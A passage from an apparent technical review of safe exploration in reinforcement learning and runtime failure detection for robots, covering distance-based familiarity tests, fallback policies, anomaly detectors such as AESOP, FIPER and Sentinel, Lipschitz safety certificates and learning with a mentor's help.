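In the helicopter task, García and Fernández stored every step of 100 baseline flights, about 600,000 cases, and always copied the action from the nearest one, but the helicopter kept crashing. They think small copying errors added up until the helicopter was far from every stored case, where the nearest case's action was wrong. With the memory built using a threshold, which held at most 49,735 cases, the helicopter flew without crashing.

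In the second phase, the agent looks for improvements by adding random noise to the copied actions. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, sets how much risk the agent takes. When it reaches an unknown state, the baseline takes over until the state is known again. The agent updates its memory only after episodes whose total reward came within 5% of the best so far:

- In a known state, it replaces the stored action with the noisy one if r + γV(s′) > V(s), meaning that the reward plus the discounted value of the next state beat the old estimate.
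- It adds the unknown states it passed through as new cases, with the baseline's actions.

Good episodes can therefore extend the known region. When the memory is full, the agent deletes the cases it uses least. A forgotten state becomes unknown, so the baseline policy takes over there again. In a memory of failures, deleting a case could instead erase a warning.

### Noise, returns and failures

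The four simulated tasks were parking a car around an obstacle, balancing a pole on a cart, hovering a helicopter in wind, and running a company against five programmed competitors. With σ = 0, the agent had no failures in the parking, helicopter and business tasks, but it discovered no better actions. The best returns in these tasks came at noise levels 10 to 100 times higher than levels that caused no failures. In car parking, σ = 0.09 gave a total return of 3,053 over 500 trials, compared with about 2,375 for the baseline, but it caused 78.8 collisions on average, or about one every six trials. At σ = 0.9, the car collided more often and earned less.

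García and Fernández compared PI-SRL with two other methods. The first, which won the helicopter task in a 2009 competition, evolves neural networks from copies of safe controllers. In the helicopter task it scored slightly higher than PI-SRL over 5,000 episodes (−71.3 million against −75.7 million) but crashed much more often. With a tenth of the noise, PI-SRL never crashed, but its total was −180 million. The second method learns the probability of failure and weighs it against the expected return. It has to fail repeatedly before its estimates are any good, and in the business task it did not go bankrupt often enough to learn them.

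The reward also moves the known region toward or away from danger. In the pole-balancing task, the reward is highest when the pole is upright and the cart is centered, far from failure, so the known region contracted toward the center. The failure rate over the last 8,000 trials was about half the rate over the first 4,000. In the parking task, the shortest route passes close to the obstacle, and the known region moved there. García and Fernández acknowledge that the agent will often fail while exploring if the known region borders the dangerous one.

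In another parking test, σ = 0 did not prevent collisions after conditions changed. The agent had built its memory while the steering had a random error of 0.1. When the researchers raised the error to 0.3, the car collided repeatedly. The state contains only the car's position and angle, so a familiar position still counted as known after the steering had become less reliable.

### Where the threshold puts the edge

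PI-SRL assumes that the known region contains no error states, meaning states in which the agent has already done damage. Whether this is true depends on θ. The table uses the three safe drives in the ledge memory, at (0.5, 0.2), (1.0, 0.5) and (1.2, 0.8), as the stored cases. It shows how many of the three recorded falls began in states that would count as known, and how much of a safe approach, from 1.5 m to 0.7 m at 0.5 m/s, the agent would hand to the baseline.

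| θ | Falls that began in known states | Safe approach handed over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 of 3 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 1 of 3 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 3 of 3 | 0% |

With θ = 0.6, the known region includes the edge, because (0, 0.2) is only 0.5 from a safe drive. With θ = 0.1, the robot keeps handing over control on safe floor and learns little. More safe cases would reduce these handovers, but however many were added, the falls would stay in the known region at θ = 0.6.

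García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between successive states in a run of the baseline. For a robot driving steadily at 0.5 m/s, θ is 0.05 if the robot makes ten decisions per second and 0.5 if it makes one. The edge is in the same place in both cases, but the larger threshold includes two of the three falls.

The assumption also fails if the stored cases are unsafe. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that when an agent learns from records, staying close to the data keeps it safe only if the data exclude unsafe states.

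Another assumption is that Euclidean distance suits the task. Nearby states must have similar best actions, and similar actions in them must have similar effects. García and Fernández chose tasks where earlier work had used this distance successfully, and they did not study learned distances. In the business simulator, a single distance threshold of 100 applied across 12 variables, including material costs and economic productivity. The assumption fails near a ledge, where two positions a few centimeters apart can lead to very different outcomes.

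### What a fallback must be able to do

The baseline also has to be safe wherever the agent calls it, but a controller that has demonstrated safe parking, for example, may never have had to recover from a skid. García and Fernández say that the baseline cannot give the right action in every state, and ask only that its actions be safer than random ones.

Even a perfect baseline can take over too late. In 2008, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, gave definitions that separate these cases. They call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a set limit. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from there, much like the dead ends in the sepsis study. A state is critical if the agent can still escape but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. All other states are safe. A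 fallback then works under three conditions:

- The agent starts in a safe state.
- The fallback takes over before the agent enters a supercritical state.
- From every critical state, the fallback reaches a safe one in a finite number of steps without a fatal transition, and in safe states it takes only safe actions.

Their simulated gas turbine shows why the second condition is hard to check by looking at the current state. Burning more fuel, f, increases the reward, but high fuel makes a damaging hum, h, build up. At each step the controller can change f by 0.05, and the hum becomes 2fh or f/5, whichever is larger. The reward is 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)², and anything below −1 is fatal. At f = 0.9 and h = 4 the reward is 2.66, but every choice leads to a fatal transition within two steps. Even if the controller cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the hum rises to 6.8 and then to 10.9, and the second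 reward is −2.04.

The ledge robot has the same problem. With the same brakes as before, it needs 0.125 m to stop from 0.5 m/s. With θ = 0.5, a robot moving at that speed doesn't leave the known states until it is 0.1 m from the edge. The baseline then brakes immediately, but the robot still falls.

Hans and colleagues test directly whether the fallback would still work, rather than relying on familiarity alone. Before trying an action, their agent estimates the lowest reward it would receive if it took that action and then followed the fallback. The agent explored large parts of the turbine's state space without a fatal transition. With a weaker fallback, learned from only 324 recorded steps, it also stayed safe but explored less, because more actions looked unsafe.

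### Handing over gradually

García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the late handover by letting the baseline act more often as the agent approaches the limit of the known region. If d is the distance to the nearest case, the baseline acts with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = k(d/θ − 1) + 1.

The setting k controls how sharply the probability p rises with distance. With k = 6, p is 0.7% at a stored case, 12% halfway to the threshold, 73% at the threshold and 98% at one and a half times the threshold. The "+ 1" shifts the curve toward earlier handovers. (The printed formula shifts it the other way, but the paper's description matches the version here.) With probability 1 − p, the agent copies the nearest case and adds noise, as before. Using an existing policy for a random share of decisions is called policy reuse. It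 also made the separate copying phase unnecessary, because the baseline makes every decision when the memory is empty.

The shift reduces missed dangers but causes more false alarms. In helicopter episodes of 6,000 steps with k = 12, it cut the number of steps on which the agent treated an unknown state as known from 122 to 47, but raised the number on which it treated a known state as unknown from 483 to 739.

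With the shift and k = 1, 3 or 6, the helicopter never crashed in ten runs of 5,000 episodes each. At k = 6 it also performed about as well as under PI-SRL, where it did crash. At k = 12 the curve is close to the old step function, and crashes returned. The business task showed the same pattern, but ten runs of 100 episodes are much weaker evidence. Even with no bankruptcies in 1,000 episodes, the true rate could be about 0.3%.

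These results depended on a safe baseline. When the baseline occasionally crashed, the new method still learned to hover well and crashed far less than PI-SRL, but it did crash sometimes.

Random handovers can also interrupt the baseline before it has made the robot safe. Suppose the robot needs five braking steps in a row to stop, and it stays exactly at the threshold distance. The chance that the baseline controls all five steps is 0.73⁵, or about 21%. A designer could prevent these interruptions by leaving the baseline in charge until the robot is well inside the known region.

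### From distance to predicted recovery

Recent systems mostly predict what will happen next instead of measuring the distance to stored cases. In the method that *Bresa* (2025) builds on, a network estimates the risk of the proposed action, and a recovery policy takes over if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, predict whether the agent still has time to recover. They train a safety policy in simulation and estimate how many steps it would need to return to a set of safe states. That number jumps from finite to infinite where recovery becomes impossible, but a neural network tends to smooth over the jump and rate unrecoverable states as recoverable. A θ that includes the edge makes the same mistake. They therefore add an estimate of how close the agent will come to failure, and can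 base both estimates on the worst predicted outcomes instead of the average. They also use separate thresholds for taking control and giving it back. In their simulated cart-pole and drone tasks, doing nothing leads to failure, so the agent cannot rely on an emergency stop.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the agent a safety budget d for each episode. Their method, SOOPER, lets the agent take an action only if

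cost so far + γᵗQ(s, a) < d,

where t is the current step and Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following a cautious fallback. If an agent with a budget of 10 has spent 4, an action with a discounted future cost of 5 passes, while one with a cost of 7 triggers the fallback. Familiarity still matters, because Q includes a penalty wherever the agent's learned models of the world disagree. But unlike PI-SRL, SOOPER evaluates the proposed action and what the fallback could do after it.

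Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode of learning, with a chosen probability. The proof assumes that the fallback is safe under every plausible model of the world and that the agent's uncertainty estimates are correct. Because the guarantee limits only the average cost, a single run can still exceed the budget. They tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. Over five repetitions, it earned roughly twice the fallback's reward and kept the measured cost within the limit throughout.

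These methods still depend on what the fallback can do. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a power-grid controller that hands control to an optimizer when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold set from held-out data. The optimizer enforces the modeled limits one step at a time, so it could choose an action that is acceptable now but leaves no acceptable action later. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, prove that their switching rule preserves a fallback's ability to reach a goal and stay there. They note that the rule does not detect or prevent violations of other constraints, so a robot with this guarantee could still hit someone on its way to the goal.

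## Detecting unfamiliar situations in robots

The familiarity test in PI-SRL compares a few numbers, such as a car's position and angle. A robot that relies on a camera needs a test that works on images. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) showed in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* that looking up an image's nearest neighbors can work well, though the results depend heavily on the embedding.

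### The distance to the k-th neighbor

Sun and colleagues' method takes the embedding φ(x) of an image x from the layer just before the output of a neural network trained to classify images. It divides the embedding by its length, z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖, which keeps only its direction, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). It then measures the distance from z to its k-th nearest neighbor among the training images' embeddings and classifies the image as unfamiliar if that distance is above a threshold. Sun and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images are classified as familiar, which requires no examples of unfamiliar ones.

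They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of ten kinds of objects. An image then looks familiar only if 50 stored images are close to it, so a few dangerous images stored as normal by mistake can't make similar images look familiar. But a normal situation with fewer than 50 stored examples can set off false alarms.

Across five sets of unfamiliar images, the nearest-neighbor test wrongly accepted an average of 29% as familiar. The main alternative, which used the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 38%. This distance measures how far an embedding lies from a group's average, relative to how much the group varies in that direction. The Mahalanobis test did better on three of the five sets but accepted 84% of a set of photos of places. Training the network to place images of the same kind closer together lowered the share wrongly accepted to 11% with nearest neighbors and 17% with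 a Mahalanobis method, so a better embedding helped more than a better distance did. Even then, the nearest-neighbor test accepted 39% of the images from a similar collection of other kinds of objects.

### Comparing scenes in words

A drone may be able to land perfectly on a rooftop that is on fire. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, designed a system called AESOP to catch hazards of this kind. An object detector turns the camera image into a short description, and a language model turns the description into an embedding e. The memory holds embeddings eᵢ from normal operation. The simplest version of the score is

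s(e) = −maxᵢ cos(e, eᵢ),

where cos is the cosine similarity. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so this score ranks scenes exactly as the nearest-neighbor test does with k = 1.

AESOP scores each stored observation against all the others, leaving out the observation itself because it would match perfectly. It sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of these scores.

Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on simulated driving scenes with objects that real cars had misinterpreted, such as a stop sign on a billboard or a truck carrying traffic lights. They used the language models MPNet and Mistral to embed descriptions of the scenes, and CLIP to embed images directly. They also had GPT-4 and its vision version, leading models of the time, judge each scene without a memory.

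| Method | Unusual scenes caught | Normal scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet with memory | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral with memory | 95% | 5% |
| CLIP with memory | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-4, from text | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-4 with vision, reasoning step by step | 89% | 10% |

The two text embeddings used the simulator's true list of objects, so a real object detector's errors could lower their scores. In other tests, accuracy depended more on how many kinds of normal objects the memory covered than on the number of observations.

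On a computer small enough for a drone, detecting the objects and embedding the description with MPNet took about 0.05 seconds, which allows 19 checks a second. Mistral was much more accurate, but its embedding step alone took 0.32 seconds, which allows about three checks a second.

### Keeping fallbacks open during the delay

An unusual object may be harmless, so when an alarm goes off, AESOP uses a slower language model to decide whether to continue or which fallback to use. When a keyboard on the ground set off the alarm on a real drone, the model correctly let the drone land. In tests on written air taxi scenes, GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. The language model removes false alarms but can also dismiss real dangers. If the alarm catches 95% of dangers, the language model catches 89%, and their errors are independent, the system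 responds to about 85%.

On the drone, GPT-3.5 also took 3.1 seconds on average to answer, and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. With the same brakes as before, the ledge robot takes 0.5 m to stop from 1 m/s. If it keeps driving while it waits 3.1 seconds for an answer, the alarm must come at least 3.6 m before the edge.

AESOP's planner computes a route for the task and a route to each fallback area, such as an alternative landing site. It requires the fallback routes to be identical for the first K steps, where K is the longest the designer expects an answer to take after an alarm. During that wait, the robot follows the shared stretch, usually slowing down, so it can still reach every fallback area when the answer arrives. Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot then reaches the chosen area within a fixed number of steps, assuming that the planner's model of the robot's motion is exact and that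 the answer arrives within K steps.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the area that the language model chose. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the model's delay in answering succeeded in 23%, and one that began planning only after the alarm succeeded in 15%. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, less than half the time GPT-3.5 needed on the real drone. The researchers do not specify what the robot should do if the answer comes too late.

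### One alarm per second

A threshold at the 95th percentile flags 5% of normal observations. At 20 checks a second, that averages one false alarm per second. If the checks were independent, the chance of a minute without a false alarm would be 0.95¹²⁰⁰, or effectively zero.

In practice the alarms come in runs, because consecutive camera frames are nearly identical. A harmless but unusual object that stays in view for ten seconds can cause 200 alarms in a row. The robot could then go 190 seconds without one, and the average would still be 5%. A person would experience this as one false alarm every 200 seconds, which is much easier to tolerate, but the designer can't tell from the percentile alone whether the alarms will cluster this way.

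Nearly identical frames can also make the threshold too strict. Suppose the memory holds video from one flight, and the designer sets the threshold by leaving out each frame in turn and finding its best match among the rest. The frame recorded a twentieth of a second earlier may match it with a similarity of 0.99. On the next flight, under slightly different light, the best match for a normal scene may be only 0.93, so the filter could flag nearly everything. The designer can avoid this by using several flights and leaving out a whole flight at a time.

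Adding up scores over a short window filters out brief glitches. Suppose the score is normally 1 and the window covers the last ten checks. A single spike to 5 raises the sum from 10 to 14, while a lasting rise to 2 brings it to 16 after six checks. A threshold of 15 ignores the spike and catches the lasting change within 0.3 seconds. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, which introduced the FIPER detector, found that judging each moment separately flagged most successful runs. Adding up scores from the start of the run recognized failures late, mainly because failed runs last longer.

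Conformal calibration limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole run instead of at a single check. The designer records the highest score in each of n successful runs and uses the largest of these as the threshold. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1 runs. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is therefore 1/(n + 1), or 5% with 19 runs, however many checks each run contains. With only ten runs, the limit can't be set below about 9%.

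Scores often rise and fall predictably during a task, so many detectors use a threshold that changes over time. They compute the average score of successful runs at each moment and add a margin wide enough that most of those runs stay within the threshold from start to finish. Ma and colleagues use this method, as does *SAFE*. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses a constant threshold because some of its tasks vary too much in length for moments in different runs to line up.

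None of these methods limits missed failures.

### Do simple distances hold up?

Newer detectors monitor generative robot policies, which learn from human demonstrations and can propose different movements for the same image. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares nine scores for monitoring such policies. Their approach, FAIL-Detect, uses only successful runs for training and calibration. For the simplest distance score, they grouped normal observations into 64 clusters and measured how far a new observation was from the nearest center.

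Two of the learned scores, random network distillation and logpZO, did best in simulation. Random network distillation trains one network to copy the outputs of a second, fixed network on normal observations, and the copy is usually poor on unfamiliar ones. The logpZO method trains a network to turn normal observations into random noise of a standard size, and unfamiliar observations tend to produce noise that is too large.

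In 16 comparisons of accuracy on simulated tasks, logpZO ranked in the top three 11 times, random network distillation 10 times and cluster distance 3 times. The gap was smaller on real robots that folded towels and cleaned up spills, where they ranked in the top three 9, 8 and 7 times out of 12, respectively. Cluster distance also performed poorly in FIPER's tests on five other tasks, where it flagged 76% of successful runs.

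Individual neighbors did much better than clusters in *SAFE*, which tested detectors on vision-language-action models, a type of policy that follows written instructions. Its nearest-neighbor score uses both successful and failed runs:

s = (distance to stored successes) − (distance to stored failures).

If a new object puts the robot 5 away from both, the score is 0. If the robot then drops the object and moves to within 2 of the stored failures, the score rises to 3. A familiarity test would react the same way to both situations.

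The table shows how well each score separated failed from successful runs in simulation, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The detectors had training data from the familiar tasks but not from the new ones.

| Score | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster distance | 64.4 | 58.4 |
| Random network distillation | 74.6 | 66.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.5 |
| logpZO | 79.7 | 71.0 |
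| Nearest neighbors, cosine | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| Small network trained on successes and failures | 81.4 | 78.0 |

Nearest neighbors beat both learned novelty scores, and the researchers think those scores had overfitted to the training tasks. The trained network's advantage appeared almost entirely on new tasks. In Seligmann and colleagues' tests, neither learned novelty score beat a Mahalanobis distance on average, which needed no extra training. Simple distances therefore work fairly well, as long as the memory isn't reduced to a few dozen cluster centers.

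### Unfamiliar runs that succeed

A test can detect unfamiliar situations accurately and still predict failure poorly. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) tested a policy that closes a box with two simulated robots. When Agia changed the box's size and shape, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors based on the similarity of embeddings flagged every one of these runs, including the successful ones. They had detected the new box, but an operator could not use their warnings to predict which runs would fail.

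The reverse error occurred with the original boxes, where one of the three detectors, which used the policy's own embeddings, caught only a quarter of the failures. A robot can fail even in a scene that looks much like its training data.

Sinha and colleagues found a similar problem with CLIP. In their main driving test, the memory included normal scenes from the same routes where the unusual objects appeared. When they left those routes out, the share of normal scenes that CLIP flagged as unusual rose from 5% to 57%, because new scenery also changed the embedding. Text descriptions avoided this problem because they leave out most of the scenery.

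Xu and colleagues gave a robot a green towel after training it with white and gray ones. In another task, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it. With thresholds set under normal conditions, some detectors flagged nearly every successful run. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but collecting those runs requires letting the robot operate in the new conditions first. *SAFECAST* also tries to fix the problem by changing which runs are used to train the detector and set its threshold.

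Whether these alarms are mistakes depends on how much harm a failure would do. With the altered boxes, stopping every run would prevent 59 failures and 41 successes per 100 runs. That may be worthwhile if a failure could injure someone, but a household robot that encounters new objects every day would get little done. Xu and colleagues also note that many successes in changed conditions were slow or jerky, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures.

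### Checking the robot's plans

The policy's planned movements provide a second signal. Many generative policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. Suppose the old plan puts the robot's hand at 10, 12 and 14 cm at the next three moments. If the new plan puts it at 10, 12 and 15 cm, the average difference is 0.33 cm. Seligmann and colleagues divide this by the range of the new plan, here 5 cm, which gives 0.07. If the new plan is 4, 2 and 0 cm instead, the average difference is 10 cm, the range is 4 cm and the result is 2.5. Dividing by the range gives the same mismatch a higher score when the robot is moving slowly and precisely. Seligmann and colleagues also average the scores over time, because a single change of plan may be justified.

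A robot can also have several good plans at once. To account for this, *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced Sentinel, a monitor that samples many plans at each step and measures how much their distribution changes from one step to the next. In the altered-box test, this method caught 99% of failures and flagged only 7% of successes. However, it is slow. When Xu and colleagues sampled 256 plans per step, it took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO.

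FIPER measures how scattered the sampled plans are at a single moment using entropy, which depends on how many bins the plans occupy and how evenly. Variance can be misleading here. Suppose half of the plans move the hand 10 cm to the left around an obstacle, and half move it 10 cm to the right. The policy has two clear options, and the plans have a variance of 100 cm² and an entropy of 1 bit. If the plans instead fall evenly into eight bins between those two points, the policy has no clear option. The variance drops to about 33 cm², but the entropy rises to 3 bits, correctly indicating greater uncertainty.

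Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Across FIPER's five tasks, it was 67% for the novelty score alone, 74% for the entropy score alone, and 78% when both had to be high to flag a failure. Sentinel's plan comparison reached only 68% on these tasks, although it had classified 96% of all runs correctly in the box-closing tests, so a detector's results on one set of tasks do not reliably predict its results on another.

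How FIPER combines the scores and sets their thresholds matters as much as the scores. A "moment-by-moment" threshold is a separate percentile for each point in the run and comes with no guarantee for the whole run.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| both scores are high | moment by moment | 91% | 35% |
| both scores are high | conformal, varying | 72% | 16% |
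| both scores are high | conformal, constant | 59% | 13% |
| either score is high | conformal, constant | 93% | 57% |
| either score is high | conformal, varying | 98% | 82% |

The researchers set the conformal limits between 1% and 10%, but even the strictest combination flagged 13% of successes. Many test runs took place in changed conditions, which the guarantee does not cover.

Seligmann and colleagues' method raises an alarm when either the Mahalanobis distance or the inconsistency between plans is too high. With one policy, on a task with blocks, plan inconsistency scored 0.95 out of 1 and the distance scored 0.73. With another policy, on a task with a drawer, the distance scored 0.90 and plan inconsistency scored 0.83. The combination scored 0.81 on the blocks, worse than plan inconsistency alone, and 0.91 on the drawer. It still ranked among the top three methods on nearly every task,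 which is useful to a designer who doesn't know in advance how a robot will fail. Plan inconsistency was good at catching jerky movements, while the distance was better when the robot kept repeating a failed action. Running both checks added at most 3 milliseconds per decision.

Neither signal is likely to catch a robot that steadily does the wrong thing in a familiar scene, such as stopping early or ignoring an instruction. Sentinel adds a vision-language model that checks a video of the run for progress on the task. Comparing plans caught 44% of such failures. Adding the video check raised this to 93%, but also increased the share of successful runs flagged as failures by 7 percentage points. The model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for a robot that has stalled but too slow for one that is about to hit something.

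Agia also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair into place. In 10 failed and 10 successful runs, comparing plans caught 8 failures and the video check caught 9. Together they caught all 10, with one false alarm. With only 10 failed runs, the true rate of missed failures could still be as high as 26%.

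## What can be proved from distance

The robot detectors can limit false alarms but not missed dangers. A designer can also use a memory to help guarantee that a particular state is safe, if they know how quickly safety can change with distance.

Suppose each state has a safety margin, a number that is positive when the state is safe. The Lipschitz constant L is an upper limit on how much the margin changes per unit of distance. If a stored state has margin m, a state at distance d from it has a margin of at least m − Ld. This is positive when d is less than m/L, so every state within that distance of the stored state is safe.

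For the ledge robot, a natural margin is the distance that would be left to the edge if it braked now. With the same brakes as before, it needs v²/2 meters to stop from speed v, so at p meters from the edge the margin is p − v²/2. At (1.2, 0.8) this is 0.88 m. The margin's steepest slope at speed v is √(1 + v²), so for speeds up to 2 m/s, L is √5 ≈ 2.24. The memory can therefore certify every state within 0.88/2.24 ≈ 0.39 of (1.2, 0.8) as safe, meaning that the robot can still stop before the edge, though it may have to brake immediately.

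The stored drive at (0.5, 0.2) has a smaller margin, 0.48, so its certified radius is only 0.21. PI-SRL used the same radius around every case, and a large radius included the edge. The certified radius shrinks near danger and never extends into it. If the measured margin m can be wrong by up to E, the radius becomes (m − E)/L. With E = 0.2, the radius around (1.2, 0.8) falls to 0.30.

The same reasoning can extend a set of safe states. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues assume that an action leaves two nearby states at most L times as far apart as they started. Suppose L is 1.5, everything beyond 0.50 m from an edge is already safe, and backing up once took a robot from 0.50 m to 0.60 m. From 0.45 m, the same action must end within 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075 m of 0.60 m, which is inside the safe region, so 0.45 m is safe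 too. Repeating the argument extends the region toward 0.30 m, where the robot might not move back at all. Extending it farther requires a new record from closer to the edge.

### Why the designer needs L in advance

An L that is too large is still valid but makes the robot overcautious, while one that is too small can certify a fatal state as safe. Estimating L from the robot's own experience is risky because the steepest changes may lie in states it has not visited.

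Suppose the ledge robot has never driven faster than 0.5 m/s. At those speeds its margin changes by at most 1.12 per unit of distance. If the designer uses this as L, the stored drive at (1.0, 0.5), with a margin of 0.875, certifies every state within a distance of 0.78. That includes (0.6, 1.15), where the robot needs 0.66 m to stop and has only 0.6 m. Driving faster would reveal that the margin changes more steeply at higher speeds, but the robot has no valid certificate for doing so.

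*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about machines that tune their own settings by trial and error. Each trial must keep some measured quantity above a safety limit. Estimating L requires trials that must already be safe. For the same reason, the designer can't adjust the safety mechanism during a practice phase.

Safety guarantees can fail when designers guess the values they depend on. SafeOpt, a method from 2015, combines a Lipschitz constant with a statistical model of the unknown function. Its published implementations replaced the model's theoretical error bounds with rules of thumb. With one such rule, 2,862 of 10,000 simulated runs included at least one unsafe setting, compared with none under valid bounds. However, the valid bounds depend on a measure of the function's complexity, and a wrong value for it made 1,338 runs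 unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic way to work out that measure beforehand.

Their alternative, LoSBO, decides which settings are safe using only L and a limit on measurement error. If both are correct, it never tries an unsafe setting, even if its statistical model is bad. An engineer can sometimes derive L from physics, as with the braking distance above. In the SafeOpt tests, the researchers calculated L from the test function and added 10%. That calculation is impossible for a machine whose behavior is unknown.

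### Learning from a mentor

A memory can also store what a trusted mentor did. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for the right action at any step. The agent never learns how risky an action was. It can only remember the mentor's answers and apply them to similar situations.

Let μ(x, y) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action y in situation x, and let π(x) be the mentor's action there. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization:

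|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Copying the mentor's action from a nearby situation x′ is almost as safe as asking the mentor again. If L is 0.2 and the situations are 0.1 apart, copying adds at most 0.02 to the risk.

This assumption requires a cautious mentor. Suppose the mentor starts braking 0.3 m before the point where driving on becomes fatal. At that point, the nearest example of the mentor driving on is 0.3 m away, and copying it would lower the chance of survival from 1 to 0, so L must be at least 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3. If the mentor brakes only 1 cm before the fatal point, L must be at least 100. If the mentor brakes at the last possible moment, no finite L is large enough, and the assumption fails.

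The agent's overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each step. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. This is a stricter standard than the usual one in learning theory, which requires only that the average loss per step approach zero. An agent that runs a risk of 1/√T at each of T steps meets the usual standard, because 1/√T approaches zero as T grows. But with T = 10,000, the risk is 1% per step and the overall chance of survival is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

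### Why a few questions may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization is not enough by itself. If an agent asks its mentor about a share of steps that shrinks toward zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly does not survive, even though the mentor is certain to.

The proof constructs a world where each situation is a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent has two possible actions. The line is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss in each decides which action is perfectly safe there, so knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in another. The other action is safe at both ends of the section and slightly risky in between. With L = 1, its risk can rise to only 1 in 20,000 at the midpoint.

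If the agent has a million steps and 1,000 questions, its questions cover at most a tenth of the sections, so it has to guess on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about 450,000 of them. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, which leaves the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving them all. It would do no better if it knew L and every future situation in advance.

In the general proof, the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps. If there were as many sections as steps, the risk within each would be too small to add up to near-certain disaster.

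### When asking for help works

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. The class of rules of the form "brake if the edge is nearer than some distance" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes far from the edge but drives on close to it. In the coin-toss world, the class must grow more complex with every added section.

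Plaut and colleagues prove their positive result under either of two conditions. The first is that the class has finite VC dimension and situations don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. The second is that the class has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter requirement under which an adversary can choose each situation. The braking rules don't have finite Littlestone dimension, so the result covers them only under the first condition.

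The algorithm chooses a number ε in advance. At each step it does the following:

1. It picks one of the candidate policies at random, favoring those that have agreed with the mentor. That policy proposes an action.
2. It finds the nearest stored situation in which the mentor took the same action.
3. If that situation is farther away than ε^(1/n), where n is the number of dimensions, it asks the mentor and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

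It also asks at random times to check which policies agree with the mentor.

The lookup depends on the proposed action, unlike in PI-SRL. If the policy proposes driving forward and the only nearby examples show the mentor braking, the agent asks for help, even though the situation is familiar.

The number of mistakes grows at most like Tε, apart from constants and logarithms, and each one costs at most about L times ε^(1/n). Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)), which makes the number of mistakes grow like T^(1/(2n+1)) while the cost of each shrinks like T^(−2/(2n+1)). The product, which bounds the regret, is

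T^(−1/(2n+1)).

If we ignore the constants, for n = 2 and T = 100,000 this means about 10 mistakes with a risk of 0.01 each, or a total risk of 0.1. The agent makes more mistakes over longer runs, but its total risk falls. The share of steps on which it asks also approaches zero.

The algorithm doesn't require L as an input, although the regret bound grows in proportion to it. A designer who doesn't know L can be sure that the regret will eventually vanish but can't say how large it is now. The agent also inherits the mentor's faults, since the guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor. The result fails without local generalization. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid all mistakes, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible in general, even for a class with a finite VC dimension.

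### The cost of more dimensions

The regret bound falls very slowly when situations have many dimensions. Halving T^(−1/(2n+1)) takes 2^(2n+1) times as many steps. The share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor falls even more slowly, roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)). The table ignores logarithms.

| Dimensions | Increase in steps to halve the regret bound | Increase in steps to halve the bound on the share of questions |
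|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 2 | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| 5 | 2,048 times | 4.2 million times |
| 10 | 2.1 million times | 4.4 trillion times |

For the 64-number embeddings that Blundell and colleagues used, halving the regret bound would take about 7 × 10³⁸ times as many steps.

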